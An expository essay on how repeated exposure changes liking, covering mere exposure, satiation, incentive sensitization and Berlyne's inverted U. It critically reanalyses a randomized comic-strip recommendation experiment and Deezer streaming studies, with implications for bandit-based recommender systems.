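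One proposed cause is that familiar stimuli are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called *fluency*, for liking. Addante and Leynes, in *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, tested this idea by making some images clearer than others while recording brain activity, since a clear image is easier to process even if it is new. Another proposed cause is that people are wary of anything unfamiliar and relax when nothing bad happens. Neither explains why exposure increases liking more when people see many stimuli mixed together than when they see them separately. The effect also isn't universal. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a study that didn't find it with faces. The researchers suggested that people might be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone.

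**Learning to perceive a complex item** requires more from the listener. On a first hearing, a dense piece of jazz can sound like noise. By the fifth, the listener may recognize the tune when it comes back and notice what the bass player is doing. O'Brien similarly argues that a second museum visit stays enjoyable because visitors notice things they missed.

To separate the effect of learning from that of mere exposure, a researcher could play the same music to one group who listen closely and another who are busy with another task. Both groups get the same exposure, but only the attentive group should learn much about the music's structure. If learning drives enjoyment, that group's liking should rise more for complex pieces than for simple ones, and some of the gain should carry over to new pieces in the same style. The gain should also still be there a week later, unlike one caused by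 arousal.

**An acquired taste** usually starts with dislike. Few people enjoy their first black coffee or very hot chili. Repetition matters here partly because of what comes with it, such as the lift from caffeine or the company of friends. To separate this effect from mere exposure, researchers could have two groups drink the same new flavour equally often, with caffeine in only one group's drink. Mere exposure should affect both groups alike, so a larger gain in liking in the caffeine group would point to an acquired taste. The yogurt study can't separate the two effects, because over the week its participants both became familiar with the yogurt and learned what eating it was like. It would also be hard to separate them using a music service's records, which wouldn't show that someone came to love a song because it was playing on a good holiday.

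### Wanting more without enjoying more

**Incentive sensitization** differs from the other four explanations because enjoyment may not rise. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed it in 1993 to explain drug addiction. People with addictions often crave a drug more over time, although taking it gives them no more pleasure than before, and sometimes less. Robinson and Berridge argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-responsive to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as the place where the person usually takes it. That system mainly drives *wanting*, the pull to get and consume something. The pleasure of consuming it, which they call *liking*, depends largely on other brain circuits.

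Experiments on rats support the separation between wanting and liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine lose most of their wanting, so they stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, as rats do when something tastes good.

Steele describes how liking can shrink while a habit grows stronger. According to opponent-process theory, each strong emotional reaction triggers an opposite one, and repetition strengthens only the opposite one. A regular drug user therefore gets less of a high from the same dose and feels worse without it, so satiation and growing desire can exist in the same person at once.

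To identify incentive sensitization, a researcher has to measure wanting and liking separately. Wanting can be measured by how hard someone will work for a thing, how much they will pay, or how quickly they go back to it, and liking by ratings during or just after consumption. If effort rises while ratings stay flat or fall, incentive sensitization is the only one of the five explanations that fits. Incentive sensitization should also last much longer than arousal, because in animals the changes caused by drugs can persist for months or years, and the sight of an associated cue can bring the wanting back.

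Many studies measure either wanting or enjoyment, but not both. In *Sensitization and habituation of motivated behavior in overweight and non-overweight children* (2008), 8- to 12-year-olds performed a task to earn macaroni and cheese or pizza. The researchers counted an early rise in responding as sensitization, and the children who showed it went on to eat more. Responding declined more slowly in overweight children, especially those who sensitized, and all the children responded again for a new food, chocolate. But responding measures how much the children wanted the food. The early rise might reflect general arousal or a stronger desire for food, and it doesn't show that the food tasted better with repetition.

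Recommenders have the same gap in their data when they record clicks and return visits, which are closer to wanting than to enjoyment, but few ratings. If a service uses clicks as its reward and a user clicks on more short videos each week, the algorithm will treat those videos as improving arms, even if the user enjoys them less each time. How often this happens is uncertain. The evidence for incentive sensitization comes mainly from drugs, which act directly on the dopamine system, and assuming that songs or videos change the brain in the same way would be a large step.

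### Familiarity and tedium

The mere exposure effect seems to conflict with the research on satiation, since repetition raises liking in one set of experiments and lowers it in the other. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, proposed a way to reconcile them in 1970. In his two-factor account, early exposures make a strange stimulus familiar and therefore more pleasant, a process he called positive habituation. Most of the gain from familiarity comes in the first few exposures, while tedium keeps growing with repetition, so liking rises, peaks and then falls, following an inverted U.

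Berlyne's account is verbal, but a simple formula shows how it works. Let $n$ be the number of earlier exposures and $L_0$ the starting level of liking. Then

$$L(n) = L_0 + a\,(1 - e^{-bn}) - cn,$$

where $a$ is the most that familiarity can add, $b$ is how quickly it adds it, and $c$ is the tedium from each exposure. Liking peaks when one more exposure adds as much tedium as familiarity, at

$$n^* = \frac{1}{b} \ln \frac{ab}{c}.$$

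Suppose liking starts at 50, with $a = 20$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 1$. It rises to about 61 after six exposures, drops to 59 after ten, and returns to 50 after twenty. If tedium is only a quarter as strong ($c = 0.25$), liking peaks after about eleven exposures. If $c$ is 6 or more, familiarity never outweighs tedium, so liking falls from the start.

This helps explain why the two research traditions disagree. People in satiation experiments often hear a favourite song, so familiarity has already added most of what it can. In the example, they might start at $n = 10$ and experience only the fall from 59 towards 50. Zajonc's participants had never seen the characters before, so they started at $n = 0$, before any of the rise.

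Large reviews of the research fit this account reasonably well. In 1989 Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments on mere exposure and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. The effect is dependable but small, and would account for about 7% of the variation in liking. It was stronger for brief exposures and complex stimuli, and it tended to shrink or reverse over long series of exposures. We would expect all three patterns if boredom competes with familiarity, because brief or complex stimuli should take longer to become dull.

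In 2017 Montoya and colleagues looked at the shape of the relationship as well as its size. They estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and fitted each with a slope and a bend. On average the slope was positive and the bend was downward, so liking rose at first and then turned over. The inverted U appeared in some conditions and not in others:

- It appeared for every type of visual stimulus but not for sounds.
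- It appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute.
- It appeared when people rated the stimuli after seeing all of them.
- It appeared both when the exposures to one stimulus came in a block and when the experimenters mixed different stimuli together.

The two traditions also differ in when they collect ratings, since mere exposure researchers often wait until the end instead of asking after each exposure. By then some tedium may have worn off while the familiarity remains. Answering the same question 15 times may also add to the boredom. But neither familiarity nor tedium obviously explains why the curve disappears at durations between 10 seconds and a minute and then returns at longer ones. Montoya and colleagues concluded that existing theories didn't adequately account for their results.

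### Music and the inverted U

The result for sounds is awkward because many psychologists think the inverted U works best for music. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research on how liking for music depends on features such as familiarity and complexity. They judged 50 compatible with the inverted U, five mixed, and two completely incompatible.

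Part of the difference comes from what the two reviews cover. Montoya and colleagues examined repeated exposure to all kinds of sounds, while Chmiel and Schubert examined only music and included studies of complexity. A study can find that people prefer moderately complex music without playing anything twice. For example, Bownds (2025) reposts the abstract of a study in which two large samples of people chose between melodies and preferred those of intermediate predictability. This inverted U across different melodies doesn't establish that liking for a single melody will follow the same curve as it becomes familiar.

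Repetition can change how much people like music without changing the level of complexity they prefer. In one experiment, 27 people heard the same pieces seven times. They liked the pieces less with repetition, but still preferred those of intermediate complexity. If repetition had the same effect as making a piece simpler, their preference should have shifted towards the more complex pieces.

The length of the music may matter too. Experimenters often use excerpts of between 10 seconds and a minute, like the 45-second song clip in Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman's experiment. Montoya and colleagues didn't find an inverted U in this range. Full songs are longer, so the result for sounds may not apply to ordinary listening.

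The reviews also used different methods, so both could accurately describe the same evidence. Chmiel and Schubert sorted studies into categories, and they counted a study as compatible with the inverted U even if its results matched only a segment of the curve. Suppose liking for unfamiliar folk songs rises over three exposures (50, 60, 70), while liking for well-known hits falls (70, 60, 50). Sorting would count both results as compatible, while averaging them in a meta-analysis would produce a flat line (60, 60, 60).

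But the inverted U is hard to refute if a segment of it counts as support. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, another study by Chmiel and Schubert, 94 people heard five pieces in a range of styles ten times each over three weeks. Liking rose steadily with familiarity. Chmiel and Schubert considered this consistent with the inverted U or a segment of it, reasoning that ten exposures hadn't taken people past the peak. They may well be right, and the formula above also gives a steady rise when tedium is weak. However, it gives a steady fall when tedium is strong. If rising, falling and humped results all count in favour of a theory, any one of them is weak support for it.

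A U-shaped curve, on which liking falls and then rises, would still count against the theory. So would a flat line where the theory predicts a change. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert themselves looked for cases where the model fails, and examined music with extreme levels of features such as complexity. A few earlier studies had suggested that people rate such music near the bottom of the scale and still do when they hear it again. The formula can fit this result only if familiarity adds almost nothing, which would need a separate explanation.

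A stricter test would be to predict where liking peaks before collecting the data. On Berlyne's account, the peak should come later for complex pieces than for simple ones, and later for people new to a piece than for people who already know it. An experiment would need to follow the same listeners through enough exposures to show both the rise and the fall in liking. Streaming services have much longer listening histories than laboratory studies, but their records leave out songs heard elsewhere, such as on the radio or at a friend's house, so the first recorded play could be the listener's first or fiftieth time hearing the song.

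## A randomized test with comic strips

Listening records never show how the same person would have rated a song if they had heard the songs in a different order. In their 2023 field test, Leqi and colleagues used comic strips, which most people don't have strong feelings about. They randomly assigned readers to different orders to test whether an arm's average reward stays the same when only the order changes.

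### Five series, fifty strips

The first author's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Liu, 2023), also reports the experiment. The arms were five series from the website GoComics: *The Argyle Sweater* (gags), *Baldo* (family), *The Born Loser* (office), and political cartoons by Lisa Benson (conservative) and Nick Anderson (liberal). The researchers took the 60 most-liked strips of 2018 from each series, shuffled them once, and kept that order for everyone, so all readers who reached their seventh *Baldo* strip saw the same one.

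The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read 50 strips in under half an hour and rated every strip from 1 to 9. They had to spend at least ten seconds on each strip, and the rating slider showed no starting position because one might have biased their ratings. After each strip they also answered an attention-check question, such as how many characters appeared in it. Of the 360 people who finished, the researchers kept the 316 who answered at least 70% of these questions correctly.

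One group chose its own next series. Four other groups each had it chosen by a different algorithm (UCB, Thompson sampling, explore-then-commit or epsilon-greedy), and the last two groups followed fixed orders. Dropping people after random assignment can bias an experiment, for example if a dull order makes one group careless. But each person had a one-in-eight chance of being assigned to each fixed order, and an eighth of 316 is 39.5. The two groups ended up with 40 and 38 people, so neither order seems to have lost many more readers than the other.

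### The same strips in two orders

The main comparison is between the two fixed orders of the same 50 strips. The 40 people in the CYCLE group rotated through the five series ten times. The 38 people in the REPEAT group read ten strips from one series, then ten from the next, and so on.

For each series $k$, the researchers averaged each person's ten ratings, averaged those figures across the group, and subtracted:

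$$\tau_k = M_k^{\text{CYCLE}} - M_k^{\text{REPEAT}}.$$

If rewards are fixed, $\tau_k$ should differ from zero only by chance. A positive value means that people rated the series higher in rotation. A weak strip lowers both averages, so it can't produce a difference between them. In a single sequence, falling ratings could mean that the later strips are worse.

| Series | Positions in REPEAT | Difference (CYCLE minus REPEAT) | Reported 95% interval | Reported p-value |
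|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gag | 1–10 | 0.132 | −0.096 to 0.371 | 0.275 |
| Family | 11–20 | 0.290 | 0.042 to 0.549 | 0.025 |
| Political (conservative) | 21–30 | 0.445 | 0.158 to 0.744 | 0.004 |
| Office | 31–40 | 0.047 | −0.196 to 0.290 | 0.694 |
| Political (liberal) | 41–50 | 0.573 | 0.301 to 0.837 | < 0.001 |

All five differences favour rotation, though even the largest is only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

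Testing five series raises the chance of a false positive. The researchers corrected for this with Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with a fifth of the chosen error level, the next with a quarter, then a third, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They chose an error level of 10%, which makes the first three thresholds 0.02, 0.025 and 0.033. The two political series and the family series pass. At the more common 5% level, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.017, and only the two political series pass.

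The paper's appendix states Holm's formula correctly but lists the 10% thresholds as 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. Those are the thresholds for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a more lenient method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The error doesn't change which results are significant at the 10% level, but at 5% the lenient thresholds would wrongly count the result for the family series as significant.

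### Could tiredness explain the differences?

Leqi and colleagues point out that people rarely read 50 comics in one sitting, so boredom with the whole task could have affected the ratings. The REPEAT group saw the liberal cartoons last, and that series has the largest difference.

Suppose each further strip lowers a reader's ratings by $s$ points, whatever the series. The liberal cartoons had an average position of 27.5 in CYCLE and 45.5 in REPEAT, so tiredness alone would produce a difference of $18s$. The same calculation gives $9s$ for the office series, $-8s$ for the family series and $-19s$ for the gags, which the REPEAT group read before tiring. For tiredness to explain the whole liberal difference, $s$ would have to be about 0.032. The gag difference would then be about −0.60, but it was actually 0.13.

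The conservative cartoons are the most useful check on whether tiredness explains the ratings. Their average position was 25.5 in both groups, so steady tiredness should not have produced a difference, but the CYCLE group rated them 0.445 higher.

The objection also fails if tiredness doesn't build up steadily. Both groups went through all 50 positions and read all 50 strips. If a position changes every rating by the same amount, whatever the strip, its effect cancels when we add up the five series. The five differences would then have to average zero, but they average 0.297.

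General tiredness could still account for part of the liberal difference. Its effect also does not cancel out if tired people lose patience with political cartoons in particular, or if ten similar strips in a row tire people faster than a mixture does. That faster tiring would be an effect of repetition, but it would not be limited to the repeated series.

### Ratings or readers?

A more serious doubt concerns the 95% intervals. The researchers calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the actual data and records how much the result varies. They drew individual ratings rather than whole people, so a generous reader who gives every liberal cartoon an 8 counts like ten separate readers who each gave an 8. This makes the intervals too narrow.

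We can estimate how much this matters from the total ratings that Liu reports. The CYCLE group's average total over 50 strips was 316.5, with what the thesis calls a 95% confidence interval of 216 to 417. This interval probably covers the middle 95% of individual readers, which would put the standard deviation between readers at about 51 points, or 1.03 per strip. It can't be the uncertainty in the group's average, because with 40 people that would imply a standard deviation between readers of over 320. Totals can only lie between 50 and 450, so the standard deviation can't be much more than 200.

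The REPEAT interval, 201 to 427, isn't centred on that group's average of 301.6. Depending on which end is right, the standard deviation is between 51 and 64 points, or 1.03 to 1.28 per strip. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then between

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.03^2}{40} + \frac{1.03^2}{38}} \approx 0.23 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{1.03^2}{40} + \frac{1.28^2}{38}} \approx 0.26.$$

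This standard error is for the average over all 50 strips. The standard error for a single series should typically be at least as large, because a reader's average over ten strips varies more than their average over 50. But the reported intervals imply standard errors of only 0.12 to 0.15, so intervals based on readers would probably be about twice as wide.

With a standard error of 0.25, the p-values rise to about 0.02 for the liberal cartoons, about 0.08 for the conservative cartoons, and about 0.25 for the family series. The liberal p-value is then about equal to Holm's first threshold for the 10% level, and no result passes at the 5% level. The overall difference of 0.297 is about 1.2 standard errors from zero.

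The reported p-values should have avoided this problem. According to both the paper and the thesis, they come from a permutation test that shuffled participants between the groups 10,000 times and recalculated the differences, which keeps each person's ratings together. However, the p-values match the narrow intervals. The family difference is 0.290, and its interval implies a standard error of 0.129. The ratio is about 2.2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.025, exactly the reported figure. The other four p-values match almost as closely.

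The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the test shuffled individual ratings, but this relies on an estimate of how much readers differ, taken from a mislabelled interval. The appendix doesn't resolve the mismatch. The researchers have released their code and data, so anyone could check this by rerunning the test with each person's ratings kept together. Unless that rerun confirms the published p-values, the overall result is better treated as suggestive.

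### Daily readers and everyone else

Before the experiment, participants said how often they read comic strips. The researchers classified daily readers as heavy readers and everyone else as light readers, so the light group included both weekly readers and people who almost never read comics. The results for the two groups went in opposite directions.

| Series | Light readers: difference (95% interval) | Heavy readers: difference (95% interval) |
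|---|---|---|
| Gag | 0.635 (0.298 to 0.977) | −0.556 (−0.864 to −0.243) |
| Family | 0.784 (0.421 to 1.150) | −0.394 (−0.678 to −0.114) |
| Political (conservative) | 1.274 (0.860 to 1.681) | −0.694 (−1.056 to −0.325) |
| Office | 0.552 (0.198 to 0.905) | −0.647 (−0.944 to −0.350) |
| Political (liberal) | 1.475 (1.120 to 1.827) | −0.664 (−1.021 to −0.302) |

On average, light readers rated the strips 0.94 higher in rotation and heavy readers rated them 0.59 higher in blocks, so the overall result depends on the share of heavy readers in the sample. That share was about 42% in this comparison. With the same two averages, a sample with 62% heavy readers would have shown no overall difference, even though order mattered to both groups.

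These groups are small: CYCLE had 17 heavy readers and 23 light readers, and REPEAT had 16 and 22. A few generous raters among the 16 heavy readers in REPEAT would make it look as if heavy readers preferred blocks. The same people rated all five series, so this effect would appear in every one, and the matching signs down each column are not five separate confirmations.

If we assume the same spread between people as before, the heavy readers' average difference is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. The light readers' is about 2.9. The gap between the two groups is about three standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance if only this split had been possible. But the survey offered four answers on reading frequency and also asked about age and familiar and favourite genres, so the researchers could have divided the sample in many ways. They presented the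 split as a way to understand the main result, not as a hypothesis they had set out to test.

Tracking the gap in ratings between the two orders over the session helps separate an effect of order from a lasting difference between people. If one group were simply more generous, its ratings should be higher from the first strip to the last. According to Liu, the gap stayed fairly stable among heavy readers, as a difference between people would. Among light readers it grew as the session went on, which fits an effect that builds up with repetition.

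The light readers' pattern is also evidence against tiredness. In every series except family, the trend lines for the two orders moved further apart between the first and tenth strips of the series. Over those ten strips, a CYCLE reader moves 45 places through the session and a REPEAT reader only nine, so tiredness should lower the later CYCLE ratings more and narrow the gap. These are trends in small groups, and the researchers didn't test them formally.

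A direct check for baseline differences would compare ratings of the first gag strip, which REPEAT readers saw first and CYCLE readers saw second, before either order could have had much effect. If heavy readers in REPEAT rated it higher, the groups probably differed from the start. A single rating per person is very noisy, so only a large gap would be good evidence of a difference.

### Order effects and their causes

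If the differences are real, they are evidence against the fixed-reward assumption whatever caused them, because the two orders differ only in exposure history. But equal averages wouldn't have shown that rewards were fixed, because satiation and sensitization could have cancelled out.

Satiation is a reasonable explanation for the light readers' results. In CYCLE, four other strips separated consecutive strips from the same series. Readers spent an average of ten to about 36 seconds on a strip, so their enjoyment of a series had between 40 seconds and about two and a half minutes to recover. In Galak and colleagues' song experiment, a one-minute gap nearly eliminated the decline in enjoyment. The heavy readers' preference for blocks, if it is real, could mean that they got into the style of each series. Leqi and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring what they like,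 or that the two groups may tire at different rates. Different rates would fit the different patterns of decline that Galak, Kim and Redden found.

But these differences could have other causes. People may judge a strip against the one before it, and rotation changes which strip that is. Politics may also matter, since ten cartoons in a row from an opposing side could irritate a reader who would accept one among four other strips. Light readers showed by far the largest differences for the two political series. Such irritation would be a response to repetition, but it wouldn't help a recommender much in predicting how people tire of songs.

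The explore-then-commit group offers a loose check on how strong satiation was. With the settings in the paper's appendix, the algorithm explored for only six strips and then turned to the series with the highest average. According to the main text, those readers saw a single series for the remaining 44 strips, although the formula in the appendix would let the algorithm switch if another series' average overtook it. If satiation with a series were severe, this group should have done badly, but it had the highest average total of all seven groups, 324.5 compared with 316.5 for CYCLE. The difference is well within chance, and the algorithm had the advantage of showing people a series they seemed to like. Still, the result suggests that people can keep enjoying a favourite series through a lot of repetition within half an hour.

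### Total ratings and satisfaction afterwards

At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether the sequence of recommendations had "captured your preferences well". They also showed each person three strips they had read and asked whether they had rated each one 5 or higher.

| Who or what chose the series | People | Average total rating | Said their preferences were captured well | Correct about their own ratings |
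|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 71% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 70% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 70% |
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 77% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 70% |
| CYCLE | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 69% |
| REPEAT | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 58% |

People who chose for themselves were the most satisfied, but they came third on total rating. The epsilon-greedy group was the second most satisfied, despite having the second-lowest total. Leqi and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can get the highest total reward without leaving people the most satisfied, but they stress that this part of the study is exploratory.

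That conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. Thirty-three of the 41 epsilon-greedy readers said yes, compared with 30 of the 39 explore-then-commit readers. If two of the 33 had answered differently, the order of the two groups would have reversed. The clearest pattern in the table is that REPEAT came last on both measures.

Even REPEAT's low satisfaction is less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers reported a p-value below 0.01 for the comparison between REPEAT and the group who chose for themselves. But the 95% interval for the 18-point gap runs from 0.6 to 35 points, barely excluding zero. A standard two-sided test on the counts (60 of 74 and 24 of 38) gives a p-value of about 0.04, and this was one of six such comparisons.

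It's also unclear what the satisfaction question measured. CYCLE ignored its readers' ratings, yet 78% of them said it had captured their preferences well, a slightly higher share than for UCB. Perhaps people were reporting that they had enjoyed themselves, or that a mixture of five series contained something they liked.

The memory questions give another reason for caution about judgements made afterwards. Every group was right at least 90% of the time about whether they had read a strip, but much less often about whether they had liked it. On the second question, REPEAT readers were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between REPEAT and the group who chose for themselves has a p-value of 0.04, but it is again one of six comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish that repetition makes people forget what they enjoyed.

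### A design that would separate the causes

The experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated, although its code and ratings are public. Researchers studying related questions often use existing records instead. For example, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines how much novelty users benefit from, using about a million film ratings from MovieLens and listening histories from Last.fm. Those datasets are far larger than the one from the comics experiment, but they don't contain two randomly assigned groups who were given the same items in different orders.

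A better experiment could keep the comic strips and use six series. Everyone would first rate two strips from each series, in random order. These 12 ratings would measure how generously each person rates before the two groups see different strips. The researchers would then randomly pick two series for each reader, a target and a reserve. Half the readers would see 12 more strips from the target, and the other half would see 12 from the other four series. Everyone would then rate several new strips from the target and the reserve, and several more a week later.

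Both groups would have read the same number of strips by the time of the test, so ordinary tiredness would affect them equally. The reserve series shows whether an effect of repetition spreads beyond the repeated series. Let $T$ be the average rating of the target strips at the test and $R$ the average for the reserve strips. The effect specific to the repeated series is

$$D = (T_{\text{repeated}} - T_{\text{mixed}}) - (R_{\text{repeated}} - R_{\text{mixed}}).$$

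If readers who had the repeated series rate the target 5.6 and the reserve 6.1, while readers who had the mixture rate both 6.2, then $D = -0.6 - (-0.1) = -0.5$. Most of the fall would be specific to the series. The possible causes predict different results for readers of the repeated series, compared with readers of the mixture:

| Cause | Target series | Reserve series | Target series a week later |
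|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation with the series | Lower | About the same | About the same |
| Boredom from a monotonous session | Lower | Lower | About the same |
| Heightened arousal | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Mere exposure or learning the style | Higher | About the same | Higher |

Several of these could happen at once. Giving different readers 4, 12 or 24 repeated strips would help show whether enjoyment rises before it falls. Placing the same neutral strip before each test strip would give both groups the same immediate comparison, though it would also let readers recover slightly from the repetition. After the test, the researchers could also let people choose whether to continue with the target series or switch, which would measure wanting separately from enjoyment.

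The comics experiment had 40 people in one group and 38 in the other. An experiment would need about 210 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points at the 5% level, assuming readers' averages have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, as they seem to have had here. Averaging over only a few test strips would add noise and require more people. Adjusting for the opening ratings would reduce the number needed, by about half if they correlate at 0.7 with the later ones. Testing whether the effect differs by 0.3 points between light and heavy readers would take about four times as many people, even with equal numbers of each, and the researchers would need to decide who counts as a light or heavy reader before seeing any ratings.

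## What listening and viewing records show

The comic-strip readers read for half an hour, and most of them did not choose their series. Subscribers to a music service hear the same songs over months and mostly decide for themselves when to replay them. Their listening records cover far more people and repetition than any experiment. But nobody randomized what they heard, and the songs people repeat most tend to be the ones they already liked most.

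### New albums on Deezer

In *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, who work at the streaming service Deezer, followed listeners to seven albums released on November 19, 2021, including Adele's *30*. They chose new albums so that a person's first recorded exposure to a song would usually be their first anywhere.

The albums had 124 tracks in total. Over the next two months, about 125,000 people had at least 40 exposures to one or more of these tracks. The researchers analyzed exposures 2 through 40, leaving out the first because people may try a new song out of curiosity. A play counted as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds, the threshold the industry uses for paying artists, and as a skip if it was shorter.

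The share of exposures that became listens rose at first, peaked, and then slowly fell. To describe this curve, the researchers fitted a probit model, which treats each exposure as a hidden level of interest plus random noise. The person listens if the total is above zero. With $x$ as the number of the exposure, the fitted level of interest is

$$y^* = 0.7952 + 0.0048x - 0.0002x^2.$$

The slope of interest is $0.0048 - 0.0004x$, where $x$ is the number of exposures. It reaches zero at $x = 12$, so interest peaks at the twelfth exposure. The chance of a listen is $\Phi(y^*)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

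| Exposure | Fitted interest, $y^*$ | Chance of a listen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 78.9% |
| 12 | 0.824 | 79.5% |
| 20 | 0.811 | 79.1% |
| 30 | 0.759 | 77.6% |
| 40 | 0.667 | 74.8% |

The fitted listening rate rises by only about 0.6 percentage points from the second exposure to the peak, then falls by about 4.7 points by the fortieth. The paper gives the last coefficient to a single digit, and rounding alone could put the fall anywhere from about 2.5 to 7 points, though the rise would stay below one point. The quadratic also makes $y^*$ symmetrical, but Sguerra and colleagues note that the real curve isn't, so the observed rise may be steeper than the fitted one.

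For comparison, they looked at 19,000 people who streamed 30 classic rock albums, such as *Nevermind* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, in the same two months. Here the chance of a listen declined slowly from the start. The fitted peak came at about −32 exposures. A negative count has no literal meaning, but it fits the idea that most people had got to know these songs long before the records began. Berlyne's account predicts this contrast, because listeners are still becoming familiar with the new songs but can only grow tired of the old ones. However, the two samples differ in more than familiarity. Some of the listeners were different people, and people may play *Nevermind* for different reasons than a new rap album.

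Four tracks from *30* all showed an inverted U but peaked after different numbers of exposures. Sguerra and colleagues suggest using the position of the peak to measure how unfamiliar a song is to its audience. Among listeners aged 21 or under, the chance of listening started lower than among older people, then rose and fell more sharply. Age could explain this, but the albums ranged from French rap to international pop, so the age groups may also have been hearing different music.

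### Who is still listening

Requiring 40 exposures means that the same listeners contribute to every point on the curve. Without a rule like this, people who tire of a song drop out of the sample. Suppose 50 fans listen to a song on 80% of exposures, and 50 others listen on 40% and give up after the fifth exposure. The average rises from 60% over the first five exposures to 80% from the sixth onward, although nobody's interest has changed.

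But the rule also selects people by what they did later. Someone who loved a song for a week and then abandoned it at the fifteenth exposure isn't in the data. A follow-up paper, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), shows how much this selection matters. It used songs from August 2022 and grouped listener-song pairs by how many exposures they eventually reached. This time a listen meant playing more than 80% of the song. All the groups began with a listening rate of about 62%. The rate then declined in pairs that ended with 5 to 16 exposures. In pairs that reached 17 to 27, 28 to 38, or 39 to 50, it followed an inverted U, with a higher peak in the groups with more exposures.

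One explanation is that some people warm to a song and others don't. But grouping people by how long they continued can create this pattern by chance. Suppose a listener's interest starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 after every play, depending on a coin toss, and the listener drops the song when interest reaches 0. Repetition has no systematic effect on interest in this example. Even so, the averages look like this:

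| Song dropped after | Average interest, from the start to the end |
|---|---|
| 1 play | 1, 0 |
| 3 plays | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| 7 plays | 1, 2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.2, 2, 1, 0 |

The shortest sequence falls immediately, while the longer ones rise and then fall, with the highest peak in the longest. A song can last seven plays only if interest rises early, and the sequence can end only if interest falls again. The inverted U in these groups is therefore weaker evidence for a psychological effect than it appears, though this doesn't show that Deezer's listeners chose at random.

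The timing of plays raises the same problem. In many kinds of records, the gaps between a person's plays or visits get longer before they abandon an item, which looks like growing boredom. In *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) built a model of repeat consumption that produced lengthening gaps without including boredom. They explain that looking back from the last time someone consumed an item selects only items the person stopped consuming, and those are the ones whose gaps happened to grow. The 2023 Deezer study found that gaps stayed fairly stable and then lengthened, except in the group with the fewest plays. It compared songs with the same total number of plays, so each curve likewise ends at the last recorded play.

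The fall in the 2022 study is more credible, because its listeners had to reach 40 exposures but didn't have to stop there. Selecting people who kept going should favour those whose interest grew, so it could easily produce a rise of 0.6 points but would tend to hide a fall. The main alternative explanation for the fall is the passage of time, since everyone's fortieth exposure came later than their twelfth and excitement about a new album fades whether or not a person keeps playing it. In bandit terms, the arm may be partly restless. Comparing people who reached the same exposure number on different dates would help separate the effects of time and repetition, although fast and slow listeners probably differ in other ways.

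### Recent plays predict the next one

*The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) tried to predict which familiar item a person would choose next, using records of YouTube viewing, Wikipedia clicks, map searches and visits to places. It found that the best predictor of whether someone would choose an item again was how recently they had consumed it.

Their recency model supposes that a person picks an earlier moment in their own history and copies what they chose then, with recent moments more likely. If $w(d)$ is the weight on a choice made $d$ steps ago, the chance that the next choice is item $e$ is

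$$P(x_i = e) = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \mathbf{1}[x_j = e]\, w(i-j)}{\sum_{j<i} w(i-j)}.$$

The numerator adds up the weights for every earlier choice of $e$, and the denominator adds up all the weights. If the history is A, B, B, C, and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 going back from the most recent choice, C gets a weight of 1, B gets 1/2 + 1/3, and A gets 1/4. The next choice is C with probability 48%, B with 40% and A with 12%.

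The recency model predicted people's choices better than one that gave each item a fixed quality score. Combining recency with quality did only slightly better than recency alone. In the recency model, consuming something always makes the person more likely to choose it again soon, which is the opposite of satiation. Anderson and colleagues also reported no evidence of satiation in their data.

Listeners choose when to replay a song, unlike people in the laboratory experiments, which may explain why the records seem to contradict those experiments. If listeners wait until they feel like hearing a song again, they will have recovered from satiation before almost every recorded play. They could tire quickly of back-to-back repeats, but the records wouldn't show it because they avoid such repeats. People also go through phases. Someone who plays a song on Monday and Tuesday may be enjoying a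 new discovery, in which case Monday's play predicts Tuesday's without causing it. A recommender built on the assumption that recent plays cause further plays might schedule repeats that the listener would never have chosen.

A listener's own plays of a song tend to cluster, but in the radio playlists that Anderson and colleagues used as a comparison, recently played songs were less likely to come up. Radio programmers, who choose for a large audience, presumably space songs out on purpose. The schedules for repeating songs inferred from play records can therefore be opposite, depending on whether listeners or programmers chose the songs.

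### Memory as a guide to replays

Several later models borrow an equation from ACT-R, a general theory of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson developed. The equation estimates how easily a memory comes to mind. If someone played a song at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its activation at time $t$ is

$$B(t) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} (t - t_j)^{-d},$$

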